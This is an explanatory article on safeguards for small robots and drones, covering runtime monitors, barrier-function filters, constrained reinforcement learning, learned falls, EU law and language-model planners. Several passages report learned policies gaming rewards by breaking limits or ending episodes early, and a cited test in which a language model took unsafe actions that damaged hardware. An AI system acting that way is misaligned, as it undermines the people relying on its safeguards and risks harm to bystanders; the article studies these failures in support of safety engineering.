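In a simulation based on the same equations as the proof, a look-ahead of 0.05 seconds had been enough in all 4,000 runs. The proof was correct for those equations, but they left out wheel slip and motor response time, which probably explains why the real robot did so much worse. The team solved the problem by testing longer look-aheads, so the final setting is based on experiment as well as proof. The drawback is that a monitor that looks further ahead hands control to the backup earlier.

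The monitor's check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, well within the robot's 50-millisecond control cycle. But it ran on an Intel i7 processor rated at 35 watts, which on its own would drain the Create 3's battery in about 45 minutes. Calculating the regions for one backup controller took about 100 minutes on a laptop, but only has to be done once. Jäger and colleagues did not test the monitor on a microcontroller.

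### Backups that keep a drone flying

De Niza, Andersson and Moreno, in *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, used hovering as the backup for a Parrot minidrone inside a virtual fence. Their "enforcer" replaced any command that would have taken the drone outside. A drone can be inside the fence but moving too fast to stay there, so they called a state "enforceable" only if some command leads from it to another enforceable state. This condition plays the same role as *R*.

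The enforcer checked commands with Z3, a general-purpose logic solver, but the team could not guarantee how long a check would take. They therefore added a second enforcer that made the drone hover if no answer had arrived just before the deadline. When checks ran late, this simple timeout kept the drone inside the fence, so the more sophisticated safeguard still depended on a reflex. The software ran on a laptop and got the drone's position from six external cameras, so the experiment did not show that a minidrone could do all this with only its own computer and sensors.

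NASA's ICAROUS software combines formally verified algorithms for geofences, obstacles and other aircraft, and it runs on its own processor next to the autopilot. Moore, Balachandran and colleagues, in *Testing Enabling Technologies for Safe UAS Urban Operations*, describe 123 research flights in 2017 and 2018, many of which used ICAROUS. The software could back away from a no-fly zone, land, or take control, fly around the zone and hand the drone back to its autopilot. On one flight at 8 metres per second, it steered the drone around two zones on the way out and again on the way back, whereas a plain stop would have interrupted the flight at the first zone.

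A backup is useful only if the drone can still carry it out. Ancel, Moore and colleagues added a check for this to a later NASA system, described in *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*. The system could command a drone to hover, fly to an assigned landing point or land at once. A monitor developed with formal methods first confirmed that the autopilot could execute the command. For example, it permitted hovering only if the autopilot reported healthy navigation and velocity data.

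On the 54 test flights in which the system could act on its decisions, the buildings and crowds that triggered its responses were virtual, and the monitor never had to reject an order. At Docklands, the drones tried to hold position as ordered but lacked the thrust to do so in the wind. Checking navigation data alone would not have caught that, so the monitor would also need an estimate of spare thrust. The NASA drone carried two small Intel computers, which only a fairly large aircraft can lift.

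### Changing a command instead of replacing it

A safety filter usually relies on a control barrier function. This is a quantity *h* that is zero or positive when the robot is within its limits and negative when it is outside them. The filter requires that

ḣ ≥ −αh

where ḣ is the rate at which *h* changes and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The closer the robot gets to its limit, the more slowly it may approach.

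Take a robot at distance *d* from a wall that must stay at least *d*₀ away. The barrier function is h = d − d₀. Driving towards the wall at speed *v* reduces *d* at that rate, so ḣ = −v and the condition becomes

v ≤ α(d − d₀)

If *d* is 2 metres, *d*₀ is 0.5 metres and α is 1 per second, the highest permitted speed is 1.5 metres per second. If the planner commands 2 metres per second, the filter reduces the command to 1.5, so the robot slows down instead of halting. If the planner keeps commanding 2 metres per second, the robot is 1.05 metres from the wall after one second and moving at 0.55 metres per second. In theory, it never reaches the minimum distance.

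This gradual approach can take longer than a plain stop. With the same α, a companion robot moving at 0.5 metres per second starts to slow down half a metre before its minimum distance, whereas with a plain stop it could keep its speed until the last 0.18 metres. The filter is more useful when the robot approaches at an angle. If the robot drives at 1 metre per second at 30 degrees to the wall, it moves towards the wall at 0.5 metres per second and along it at 0.87. At the minimum distance, the filter removes only the movement towards the wall, so the robot continues along it, whereas a plain stop would halt the robot completely.

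With several limits, the filter looks for the command closest to the planner's that satisfies all of them. It does this by solving a quadratic program that minimises the squared difference between the two commands. With a single limit, a formula gives the answer.

The condition is harder to satisfy when a person walks towards the robot. If the person's speed is *u*, the distance shrinks at *v* + *u*, so the robot's speed must satisfy v ≤ α(d − d₀) − u. When the person is 1 metre away and approaching at 1 metre per second, the robot in the example has to back away at 0.5 metres per second. It can do this safely only if it has rear sensors and nothing is behind it. Passive safety is easier because it only requires the robot to be standing still when the person reaches it.

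The formula also assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly. To follow the limit in the example, the robot has to decelerate at αv, which is 1.5 metres per second squared at a speed of 1.5 metres per second. If its brakes can deliver only 1 metre per second squared, it will overshoot. A fixed speed cap of 1 metre per second prevents this, because αv then never exceeds what the brakes can deliver.

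Drone filters usually control acceleration instead of speed, and they face the same difficulty. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) examines it in simulation. A drone with unlimited acceleration may satisfy every barrier condition, but once the filter accounts for real acceleration limits, there may be no command that satisfies them all. The filter must then use some other response, and its guarantee no longer applies.

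### Safety filters in flight

Misyats, Harms and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Safe Reactive Navigation for Multirotors Systems using Control Barrier Functions*, built a filter into the PX4 autopilot and tested it on a small drone. The filter tried to keep the drone at least 0.7 metres from each of up to 100 obstacle points at a time, which came from a depth sensor with its range limited to 5 metres. When a person deliberately steered the drone at obstacles in a university hallway, the filter guided it over and around them and stopped it in front of a wall. In a second test, the drone flew an ellipse at up to 2.75 metres per second and avoided a panel the team placed in its way.

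The drone hit nothing, but its barrier function fell below zero a few times in the hallway, which means the drone briefly left the set of states that the guarantee covers. The team attributes this to obstacles that came into view suddenly, sensor noise and imperfect control of the drone's acceleration.

The filter needed little computation because it merged all the obstacles into a single barrier function. Each calculation took 50 microseconds with 25 obstacles and 400 with 200. Restricting the drone to directions that its sensor covered raised the time to between 2 and 2.5 milliseconds. That still fitted into the 10-millisecond control cycle, but the restriction made the drone follow its path less accurately. It also reduces the risk from blind spots but doesn't eliminate it. Misyats and colleagues point out that a drone without a map cannot be completely safe in every direction if its sensor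 covers less than 180 degrees.

Filters with more detailed models of a drone's motion have needed more computation or outside help. *FastBridge* (2026) describes a filter that works with a detailed 3D reconstruction of the surroundings, and reports four flights without a collision and a smallest clearance of 17 centimetres. A filter cycle took 34 milliseconds on average and 72 at worst, and 7 of 4,092 cycles overran their deadline. The computation did not yet run on the drone, and the guarantee covered only the model of the aircraft, not the physical aircraft.

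*Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) reports three flights among nine cylindrical obstacles. The drone avoided them all while its onboard computer, an Nvidia Jetson, ran the filter 250 times a second. But the drone got its position from external cameras, and the team had given it the exact location and radius of every obstacle, whereas outdoors it would have had to find the obstacles itself.

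Researchers using the 27-gram Crazyflie 2.1 have often run the filter on another computer. *Distributionally Robust Acceleration Control Barrier Filter for Efficient UAV Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) used a base station that sent the drone commands 100 times a second. *Gaussian Process Implicit Surfaces as Control Barrier Functions for Safe Robot Navigation* (2025) also ran its filter on the ground. The drone could not lift a suitable depth sensor, so the team modelled the obstacle, an IKEA chair, before the flight. These experiments test a filter's mathematics on a real drone, but losing the radio link would disable the safeguard.

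### Fitting the calculation onto a small chip

Some filters and controllers plan several steps ahead using model predictive control. The software calculates the best series of commands within the robot's limits, carries out the first command and then starts again. This was hard to do on a chip as small as the Crazyflie's until *TinyMPC* (2023) made it possible by doing the most demanding matrix calculations in advance and storing the results. A later version, *Code Generation and Conic Constraints for Model-Predictive Control on Microcontrollers with Conic-TinyMPC* (2024), could limit the Crazyflie's tilt to about 11 or 14 degrees during an aggressive manoeuvre and could also serve as a safety filter for another controller.

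Several teams then added a faster processor. *Tiny Learning-Based MPC for Multirotors* (2024) put a 600 MHz board with 1,024 kB of memory on a Crazyflie and ran its controller 100 times a second. *NMPCM* (2025) used a similar board to run a controller with a more realistic, nonlinear drone model. With 512 kB of memory, the controller could plan at most 18 steps ahead, and the calculation failed for longer plans.

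In *On Real-Time Feasibility of High-Rate MPC*, Wikner, Arnström and Axehill (2026) ran their solver 500 times a second on the Crazyflie's own 168 MHz chip. It was faster than TinyMPC in their tests. They could also determine before a flight whether the solver would always finish in time, which de Niza and colleagues had been unable to do for Z3. However, the only limits in their test were on the motor commands. Keeping the drone away from obstacles would add more limits and computation.

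Calculations tend to take longest when the drone is close to a limit, which is when a safeguard matters most. Grillo and Plancher (2026), in *AccelMPC*, note that at 1,000 updates a second, solvers like TinyMPC can complete only one or two rounds of calculation per update, too few to find a reliable answer once a limit affects the result. They designed a 6-gram board with a programmable chip that solves the problem up to 15.6 times as fast. With this board, a 35-gram Crazyflie avoided a moving obstacle while updating its commands 1,000 times a second. The board adds about a sixth to the drone's weight, which is a lot for an aircraft that flies for only ten minutes.

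Looking ahead can also make a filter smoother. A filter that considers only the next step may chatter, or switch on and off rapidly, near a limit. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), a review of research on tiny drones, cites a multi-step filter for the Crazyflie that reduced chattering by 78%. Computing power is therefore becoming less of an obstacle to using these filters on small drones. Sensing remains a problem because a filter cannot avoid an obstacle that the drone fails to detect.

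### What does "verified" cover?

A verified safeguard comes with a proof about a model. If the robot moves as the equations describe and certain assumptions hold, it stays within its limits. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, a paper on driverless cars that Sha co-authored, state three such assumptions:

- The monitor never accepts an unsafe command.
- The vehicle starts in a state with a safe response, and each safe response leads to another such state.
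- The safety software operates only under the conditions for which its designers validated it.

With these assumptions, the proof takes only a few lines, but making the assumptions true is much harder. For example, the laser-based detector in their design is certain to detect an obstacle at distance *x* only if the obstacle is at least *kx* + *b* tall, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the software. With invented values of 0.05 for *k* and 0.1 metres for *b*, an obstacle 4 metres away would have to be at least 0.3 metres tall. The proof would not cover a sleeping cat, which is lower than that.

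Verification sometimes extends to the code. De Niza and colleagues had to verify only their small enforcers, not the rest of the drone's software. But the bugs in NASA's polygon library, which ICAROUS used, came from translating proven algorithms into ordinary programming languages. The compiler and processor can also make a program behave differently from the proven algorithm. Wikner and colleagues relaxed some formal assumptions about the processor's state and did not account for its rounding errors, so their timing results are strong evidence but not a complete proof.

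The main controller must also be unable to disable the monitor. Nesti and colleagues divided one computer into two isolated parts using a hypervisor, a program that controls which part can use which hardware. Only the safe part could access the motors. In the pendulum test, this part had 256 MB of memory, more than 1,000 times as much as the Crazyflie has. A cheap robot could get a similar separation by running the monitor on the microcontroller that already drives its motors.

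Even perfect code can enforce the wrong requirement. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that a verified property is useful in practice only if engineers connect it to the requirements of the whole system and to assumptions about its surroundings. At the light show in Orlando, a verified geofence would still have enforced the misplaced boundary.

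### Is the extra complexity worth it?

None of these experiments compared a backup controller or filter with a plain stop on the same robot and task, so they can't show which prevents more injuries. For a slow companion robot on wheels, a backup controller or filter probably adds little safety because the robot can stand still. The main benefit is that the robot gets more work done. This can improve safety indirectly, since owners are less likely to switch off a safeguard that rarely interrupts the robot.

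Bansal and colleagues show how a designer could get some of this benefit while keeping the stop. The safety software in their earlier design for cars could respond only with a full stop, which sometimes reduced performance substantially even when nothing was wrong. In the new version, the software first sends the main controller the limit that its command would break and requests another command. The car stops only if the second command is also unsafe. A companion robot could do the same if its planner can produce a new command quickly enough.

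The case for a verified backup is stronger for drones and balancing robots because a plain stop can make them crash. A wrong model or a late calculation also has the worst consequences for these robots, so they still need a simple last resort. A controller trained to respect its limits might need fewer interventions, but neither Simplex nor a filter depends on that training.

| | Plain stop | Simplex | Safety filter |
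|---|---|---|---|
| Computing cost | A few instructions | Under 0.4 µs for the pendulum's stability check and 0.03 ms on average for the delivery robot's monitor, plus work in advance | 0.05 to 2.5 ms per cycle in PX4, and 34 ms on average in *FastBridge* |
| Model needed | Stopping distance and sensor range | The robot's motion under the backup, and the states from which it can recover | How each command changes the distance to every limit, and how hard the robot can brake |
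| Guarantee | The robot halts in time if it detects the hazard early enough and can stop safely | The backup can always recover, if the model and its assumptions hold | The robot stays within its limits, if the model holds and a permitted command exists |
| Lost performance | The task pauses or ends | The main controller loses control until the backup has recovered | The robot slows down or takes a detour but can often continue |

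## Can a robot be trained to keep itself safe instead?

Backup controllers and safety filters correct unsafe commands from a robot's control program. A designer can also train the program itself to avoid danger, usually by reinforcement learning. The program tries actions, mostly in simulation, and receives a numerical reward for good results. Over many attempts, it adjusts itself to collect more reward. The finished program, called a policy, turns sensor readings into commands.

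Training can also use stops, which end a simulated attempt, or only its reward, so that the policy learns to avoid whatever triggered them. Unlike the reflex stops described so far, these operate only during training and can't halt the robot afterward.

Duburcq, Schramm and colleagues (2022), in *Reactive Stepping for Humanoid Robots using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a walking exoskeleton for disabled people to keep its balance when pushed. A simulated attempt ended if, for example, the feet came within 2 centimetres of each other. The reward had to stay positive, because if every step lost points, the policy would score best by failing immediately to end the attempt. They write that ending attempts this way in training complements strict safety guarantees during operation but cannot replace them.

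### Ending the reward bit by bit

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, developed a version called "constraints as terminations". Whenever the simulated robot breaks a limit, it forfeits its future reward with a probability δ that grows with the size of the violation:

δ = the largest value, over all limits *i*, of pᵢ × min(cᵢ/mᵢ, 1)

Here cᵢ is how far the robot exceeds limit *i*, mᵢ is a running average of the largest recent violations, and pᵢ is the highest probability the designer allows for that limit. In practice the software multiplies the current reward and all later ones by 1 − δ. The simulated robot keeps moving, so it can still learn how to get back within the limit.

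Suppose a leg joint has a limit of 3 newton-metres and exceeds it by 0.5. If *m* is 2 and *p* is 0.25, δ is 0.0625. After one second of this, at 50 steps a second, only about 4% of the later reward is left. With half the excess, about 20% is left, so reducing a violation increases the policy's reward even before the policy can avoid violations entirely.

If any violation ended all future reward, both cases would earn nothing more, and the policy could not learn that one was better. An untrained robot also breaks at least one limit almost all the time. Chane-Sane and colleagues used more than 60 limits. If an untrained robot stayed within each of 60 limits 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would satisfy them all in only about 1 step in 560.

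They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot, Solo-12, walking on flat ground:

| Training method | Reward | Time over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation ends all future reward | 0 | – |
| Graded, with *p* set to 1 for every limit | 0 | – |
| N-P3O, based on an earlier method | 593 | 8% |
| Constraints as terminations | 683 | 0.5% |

The second row shows that grading alone was not enough. In the successful version, *p* was 1 only for collisions and hard footfalls. For the other limits, *p* rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, which allowed for mistakes early on.

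The real Solo-12 then climbed stairs, a slope and a 24-centimetre platform, with a Raspberry Pi running the policy. It succeeded in 79% of its attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. Another version, which treated following speed commands as another limit, succeeded in 91% but exceeded the torque limit 1.7% of the time. These are good results for a policy with no separate safeguard, but 0.5% still amounts to one command every four seconds. A cap in the motor controller would block every such command, though the robot might then fall.

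Kim, Fahmi and colleagues (2026), in *Flip Stunts on Bicycle Robots using Iterative Motion Imitation*, used this method to teach a bicycle robot to do front flips, ending each attempt as soon as the robot broke a limit. They argue that the robot gains nothing by learning to recover from these violations, because too much current shuts it down and a hard landing can break it. They started with loose limits and tightened them gradually so that the robot could earn some reward early in training.

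Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, used the method for a simulated spacecraft that catches tumbling debris. The spacecraft succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 trials, but only after they fixed a flaw in the formula. The formula gives each limit a single scale, *m*, for the whole task. If a robot exceeds a limit by 100 units in a rough phase and by 2 in a delicate one, the delicate phase produces a δ of only 2% of *p*, which hardly affects learning. They split each such limit into a loose one that always applies and a strict one that applies only during contact. A companion robot that drives across a room and then hands somebody a cup could need the same fix.

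Another weakness is that the policy gets no signal until it has broken a limit. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) points this out and proposes a penalty that starts to rise before the limit. A simpler remedy is to train with a stricter limit than the robot needs.

Even a well-trained policy may keep some limits far better than others. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) reports that a legged robot never violated the most important limits in 5,000 simulated attempts, which is consistent with a true violation rate of up to 0.06% per attempt. But it exceeded its softer speed limit 12% of the time on the easiest hills and 15% on the hardest.

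### Hazards that no threshold describes

A robot that stops at a fixed distance responds to a toddler and a chair in the same way, and a bumper may not detect a cable. Image recognition can tell these objects apart. In 2021, iRobot introduced the Roomba j7+, a vacuum that uses a camera and a trained recognition program to avoid cables and pet waste.

Recognition is harder on a microcontroller. In 2019, Aakanksha Chowdhery and colleagues at Google published *Visual Wake Words*, a test of whether a program can tell if an image contains a person. Programs that fitted into 250 kB of memory, slightly more than the Crazyflie drone has, were right 85% to 90% of the time. Newer ones are probably better. But a robot that checked one image a second and wrongly detected a person in 10% of empty scenes would stop 360 times in an hour. Requiring a detection in several images in a row would help less than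 one might expect, because consecutive images look similar and tend to produce the same error.

Such a detector is more useful for slowing a robot down than for stopping it, because a false detection then causes only a short delay. If the robot keeps its ordinary distance stop, anyone the detector misses is no worse off than if the robot had no detector.

A robot can also learn to detect danger in its own movement. Whether a humanoid is about to fall depends on all its joints together, not on any single angle or speed. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to predict falls of the Unitree G1 humanoid from its joint sensors and motion sensor. The network takes less than half a millisecond per prediction. Its roughly 25,000 adjustable numbers take up about 100 kB at standard precision, which even a cheap chip could store.

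The designer still has to balance earlier warnings against more false alarms. Depending on how the team labelled the training data, the network gave a warning 0.29, 0.41 or 0.70 seconds before impact and misclassified 0.04%, 0.06% or 0.16% of stable states. At 50 predictions a second, 0.06% would be 108 wrong predictions an hour. These would probably come in clusters, and ordinary walking should produce fewer than the disturbed walking in the test. The network raised no false alarms when the team gently pushed the real robot, which is encouraging, but each false alarm would make a 1.3-metre robot drop to the floor unnecessarily.

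*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) applies the same idea to the emergency stop. Its monitor predicts whether the robot would stay upright if somebody pressed the button now. A planner could use that prediction to avoid movements the robot cannot safely interrupt.

### Learning to fall

A humanoid that loses power falls over, so a trained fall may be a better last resort than a power cut. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Lyu and Wang, 2025) compared several responses to a push or disabled leg motors on a simulated G1 humanoid. Switching off all torque was the worst response by every measure, including contact force and the energy of the moving parts. Holding the starting pose was better. The trained policy had the lowest contact force and energy because it braced the body with its arms bent into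 a triangle. Earlier versions of the policy had learned to push the arms out straight, which would probably have broken the arms on a real robot.

Meng and colleagues simulated more than 5,000 falls of the same model. Their "damping" response makes the joints resist movement without driving them toward any particular pose.

| Response to a fall | Average peak contact force | Falls in which the head or hands hit something |
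|---|---|---|
| Keep trying to walk | 4,036 N | 99% |
| Hold a standing pose | 3,132 N | 82% |
| Damping | 3,138 N | 56% |
| Trained fall | 1,279 N | 0.7% |

In simulation, the trained fall cut peak force by 68% compared with walking on and by 59% compared with damping, which is the fairer comparison with a simple stop. On the real robot, it cut impulse (force multiplied by time) by 22% compared with damping, close to the 18% reduction in simulation. The much larger reduction in peak force has not been tested on hardware.

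These policies protect the robot but not the people around it. Meng and colleagues gave the head and hands the most weight because they are fragile and expensive, and nothing in the reward discourages the robot from falling on a child. An outstretched arm might even hit someone a collapsing robot would have missed. Meng and colleagues' policy also works reliably only on flat ground. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) adds vision so a robot can adapt its fall to the terrain, and the same approach might one day steer a fall away from a person.

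Training a robot to fall safely can be difficult. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning often failed to find a stable solution, and the robot learned only when it had example motions to imitate. It fell so that its padding hit the ground first. Padding has the advantage of still working if the learned policy fails.

### What happens outside the training data?

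A policy's good record applies only to situations like those in its training. Ju, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Continue, Abort, or Fall*, had a simulated G1 perform front flips while they varied its physical properties and disturbed it. With variations as large as those in training, it completed every flip. When they doubled the variations, it completed 86%, and when they quadrupled them, 15%. A verified controller can also fail outside its assumptions, but its designer has at least written them down, whereas nobody can say exactly where a neural network's safe region ends.

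Training can also miss rare hazards. Meng and colleagues collected 81,920 simulated walks to train their system. A hazard that occurs once in 100,000 walks would have a 44% chance of never appearing in a collection that size. Designers can add rare events deliberately, as this team did with six causes of falls, including slips, trips and sensor noise. But somebody has to think of each cause first, which is also a weakness of a list of rules.

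### Policies that lean on a safety layer

Many teams keep a safety filter running during training so that the robot does not crash while it learns. The policy may then never learn to act safely without the filter. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) tested this on a simulated Crazyflie drone flying a figure of eight, where a perfect flight scored 250 points.

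| How the policy learned | Score with the filter | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| No filter in training | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, with a weak penalty for each correction | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, with a penalty 100 times as strong | 211 | 211 |

The policy in the second row was useless without the filter. A stronger penalty for commands that the filter had to correct nearly removed this dependence, although the results without the filter varied widely. In these tests, no policy broke a limit with the filter on, but all of them did with it off, including those with high scores. Part of the figure of eight lay just outside the permitted area, so a drone could gain points by breaking the limit.

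In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) simulated three robots that had to cross an arena with four obstacles. A policy trained with a safety filter, using a standard learning method, collided in 98.3% of runs when the filter was removed. If the policy gives a command that would cause a collision and the filter turns the robot aside, the learning program records a good result for a bad command.

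Their remedy has two parts. The policy learns from the commands the robot carried out rather than the ones the policy proposed, and it practises on thousands of invented near-collisions, where it copies what the filter would have done. The first part alone reduced collisions to 8%. With both parts, there were no collisions in 1,800 runs across several settings. When the team trained with three robots and then put 20 into an arena, 3.3% of runs with random starting points had a collision.

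They also proved a limit on how badly such a policy can fail. Let *h* again be the distance left before the robot enters its safety margin, which a filter keeps from shrinking faster than αh. If the policy alone never exceeds that rate by more than ν, then

h ≥ −ν/α

at all times. With α at 1 per second and ν at 0.05 metres per second, the robot can enter its safety margin by at most 5 centimetres, however long it drives. This proof covers robots that can change speed instantly. For drones, which cannot, the team relied mainly on tests. In 17 of 18 flights with three or five real Crazyflies, every drone reached its goal without touching anything. A computer on the ground ran the policies, using positions from external cameras.

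One objection is that the filter doesn't have to be removed after training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained with an ideal filter loses no long-run performance if the same filter stays on in operation. An ideal filter prevents every safety violation and intervenes only when it must. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also keeps the filter on and finds that this helps, because the policy learns to avoid manoeuvres that the filter would override.

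This reply is sound as long as the filter works. Suppose the filter fails on 1 in 10,000 runs. A policy that nearly always collides without it will then have an accident about once in 10,000 runs. If the policy alone collides on only 1 run in 100, and the two failures are unrelated, accidents fall to about one in a million runs. A cheap robot's filter can fail because of a dirty sensor or a late calculation, so makers should also test the policy in simulation with the filter off, even if they will only sell the robot with it on.

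### Combining learned and fixed layers

No published experiment seems to compare a plain stop, a learned safeguard and a combination of the two on the same small robot. The closest is the work of Ju and colleagues, who trained separate policies for a flip, for breaking it off and landing on the feet, and for a protective fall. Learned monitors estimate whether the flip or the landing can still succeed, and a fixed rule with two thresholds chooses between the policies. The robot can switch from the flip towards the fall, but not back.

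| Simulated G1 with random disturbances | Flip completed | Robot fell | Head hit the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip policy alone | 62.1% | 37.9% | 27.7% |
| One policy trained to flip and limit damage | 61.9% | 37.9% | 24.0% |
| Fixed rule, feet-first landing only | 59.6% | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| Fixed rule, protective fall only | 59.6% | 40.4% | 2.0% |
| Fixed rule, both responses | 59.6% | 26.1% | 1.6% |

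The single policy learned little about protecting itself. The fixed rule prevented most head impacts but lowered the share of completed flips by 2.5 percentage points. Ju and colleagues prefer the version with both responses because it protects the robot's head best. The version that always tries to land on its feet might be safer for people nearby, since it falls less than a third as often, though its falls are harder. On another humanoid, the LimX Oli, the chosen policy achieved its aim in 15 of 18 trials, which is too few trials to distinguish a success rate of 60% from one of 95%.

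An industrial project divides the layers differently. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), tripping a light curtain, pressing an emergency button or losing the connection brings the robot to a balanced standstill. It may move again only after a person resets it. The robot also has its own lidar-based obstacle stop, but the safety case does not rely on it because nobody has established how reliable it is. A maker of companion robots could treat a learned child detector the same way, as an extra that may prevent accidents but never justifies a higher speed limit.

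### What EU law requires

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from 20 January 2027, allows learned safety functions but requires stricter checks on them. Makers of most machines may assess their own products. If a safety function has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", the maker must involve a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state to carry out such assessments. When the function is built into a machine, this duty covers only the learned system.

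The wording leaves unclear whether the stricter check applies to policies like those above, which learn before sale and then stay the same. A maker could argue that a frozen policy no longer evolves. A regulator could reply that it is just as opaque and dependent on its training data as one that keeps learning, and that opacity and data dependence are among the regulation's reasons for the stricter check.

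The regulation also requires that control systems with self-evolving behaviour keep a machine within its defined task and movement space, which in effect puts a fixed limit around the learned controller. If learned software performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data on its safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

These rules may not apply to many small household robots. The regulation excludes household appliances that EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment already covers, and a robot vacuum with Wi-Fi probably falls under that exclusion.

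## Do fixed limits still protect people when a language model directs the robot?

A robot's planner can be a language model, an AI program that interprets instructions in ordinary language and often camera images. The model often runs on a remote server because it needs far more memory than a small robot has. Even a modest model with a billion adjustable numbers, stored at half a byte each, takes up about 500 MB, roughly 2,600 times the working memory of the Crazyflie drone. The robot sends camera and microphone data to the server, the model chooses the next action, and a small processor on the robot moves the motors. That processor can also enforce reflex stops and fixed limits, as it would with any other planner.

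*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google model that serves as a robot's "high-level brain". It processes video, plans the steps of a task and sends each movement to another model, which turns images and words into motor commands. It can also call developer-written functions, such as one for navigation. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces a movement model that runs on the robot itself, for robots without a reliable connection.

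How directly a language model controls a robot affects where a limit can go. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) let several models operate robots in different ways, from direct motor commands to more abstract instructions. If the model can only call a function such as "go to the kitchen", the programmer can build a speed limit into that function. If the model commands each motor, the limit has to be in the motor controller or just above it.

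### How well do models control robots?

In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight AI agents on 456 difficult tasks with simulated robots. The agents received only sensor data and normally could not restart a task. In most tests, the simulation paused while the agent was reasoning. For 54 tasks, the team also ran a version without the pause.

| Model | All 456 tasks, with pauses | The 54 tasks, with pauses | The same 54, without pauses |
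|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.6% | 23 solved | 17 solved |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25.0% | 10 solved | 4 solved |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 24.1% | 15 solved | 5 solved |

These rates understate what the models can do in general, because the team left out tasks that it judged easy or that another model had already solved. When given complete information about the simulated world and unlimited retries, GPT-6 Astra solved 77.5% of the 391 tasks available in that form. Models also do much better at some narrow jobs. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports a 96% success rate for Google's robot models in a picking and packing trial at Mercedes-Benz.

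A failed task is often harmless, such as when a robot cannot open a fridge. But in one simulated attempt to carry in groceries, a robot directed by Claude Opus 5.5 fell over while carrying the milk. *LEASH* (2026) cites tests on real robots in which GPT-6 Astra took unsafe actions and damaged hardware. The drop in the table's last column also matters for safety, because people keep moving while a model reasons. A reflex stop on the robot's own processor can act without waiting for the model.

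### Three places for a rule

A designer can write a rule into the model's instructions (the prompt), into a separate program that checks each plan, or into the firmware (the software on the processor that drives the motors).

| Place | Example of a rule | What the rule applies to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Do not frighten the child | Anything the model can interpret | The model may misapply or ignore it |
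| Plan checker | Do not enter the nursery | Each planned step, compared with a map | The map or the checker's version of the rule may be wrong |
| Motor firmware | Do not exceed 0.3 m/s | Numbers the robot can measure or command | It ignores the purpose of the movement |

### Rules in the prompt

In *GSCE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much written rules help a language model control a drone. The models wrote code for each of 44 simulated flight tasks three times. A flight counted as a success only if the drone made every movement correctly and in order.

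| Contents of the prompt | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions and a list of functions | 7.6% | 17.4% |
| The same, with written rules | 51.5% | 59.8% |
| The same, with worked examples but no rules | 66.7% | 65.9% |
| The same, with both rules and examples | 90.9% | 89.4% |

The rules explained directions and coordinates, which are easy to get wrong. In one task, the drone had to turn 90 degrees clockwise and then fly 4 metres to its left. If it starts facing north, it should end up 4 metres north of its starting point. Code that ignores the turn would send it 4 metres west instead, 5.7 metres from where it should be.

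Examples helped most when they showed the rules in use. GPT-4 Turbo succeeded in 53.8% of its attempts when given the rules and examples that did not apply them, hardly more than with the rules alone. More examples helped little once the success rate had passed 90%.

None of these rules was a safety limit. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes. But even with the best prompt, GPT-4 Turbo failed in one attempt out of 11. It would be unacceptable for a drone to break its height ceiling that often, and an autopilot can enforce the ceiling by simply comparing the drone's height with the limit.

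Prompts are more useful for rules that are hard to turn into numbers. In 2009, roboticists dismissed Asimov's laws as impossible to build into a robot because nobody could program rules written in English. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) use language models to apply such rules directly. Their "robot constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language that a developer puts at the start of the prompt.

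The team at Google DeepMind generated its constitutions from photographs of homes and offices. One AI model suggested a hazard to add to a photograph, such as a small child beside the robot, and another edited the image. A model then wrote instructions that would be safe or unsafe in the new scene, and a rule against the unsafe ones. The software combined many of these rules into one list.

A model improves a rule by looking for a situation in which following it would have a bad result, amending the rule and repeating the process. For example, a strict ban on injuring people would stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the amended rule requires it to minimise harm. Amendments like this raised one constitution's score from 68.7% to 80.6%.

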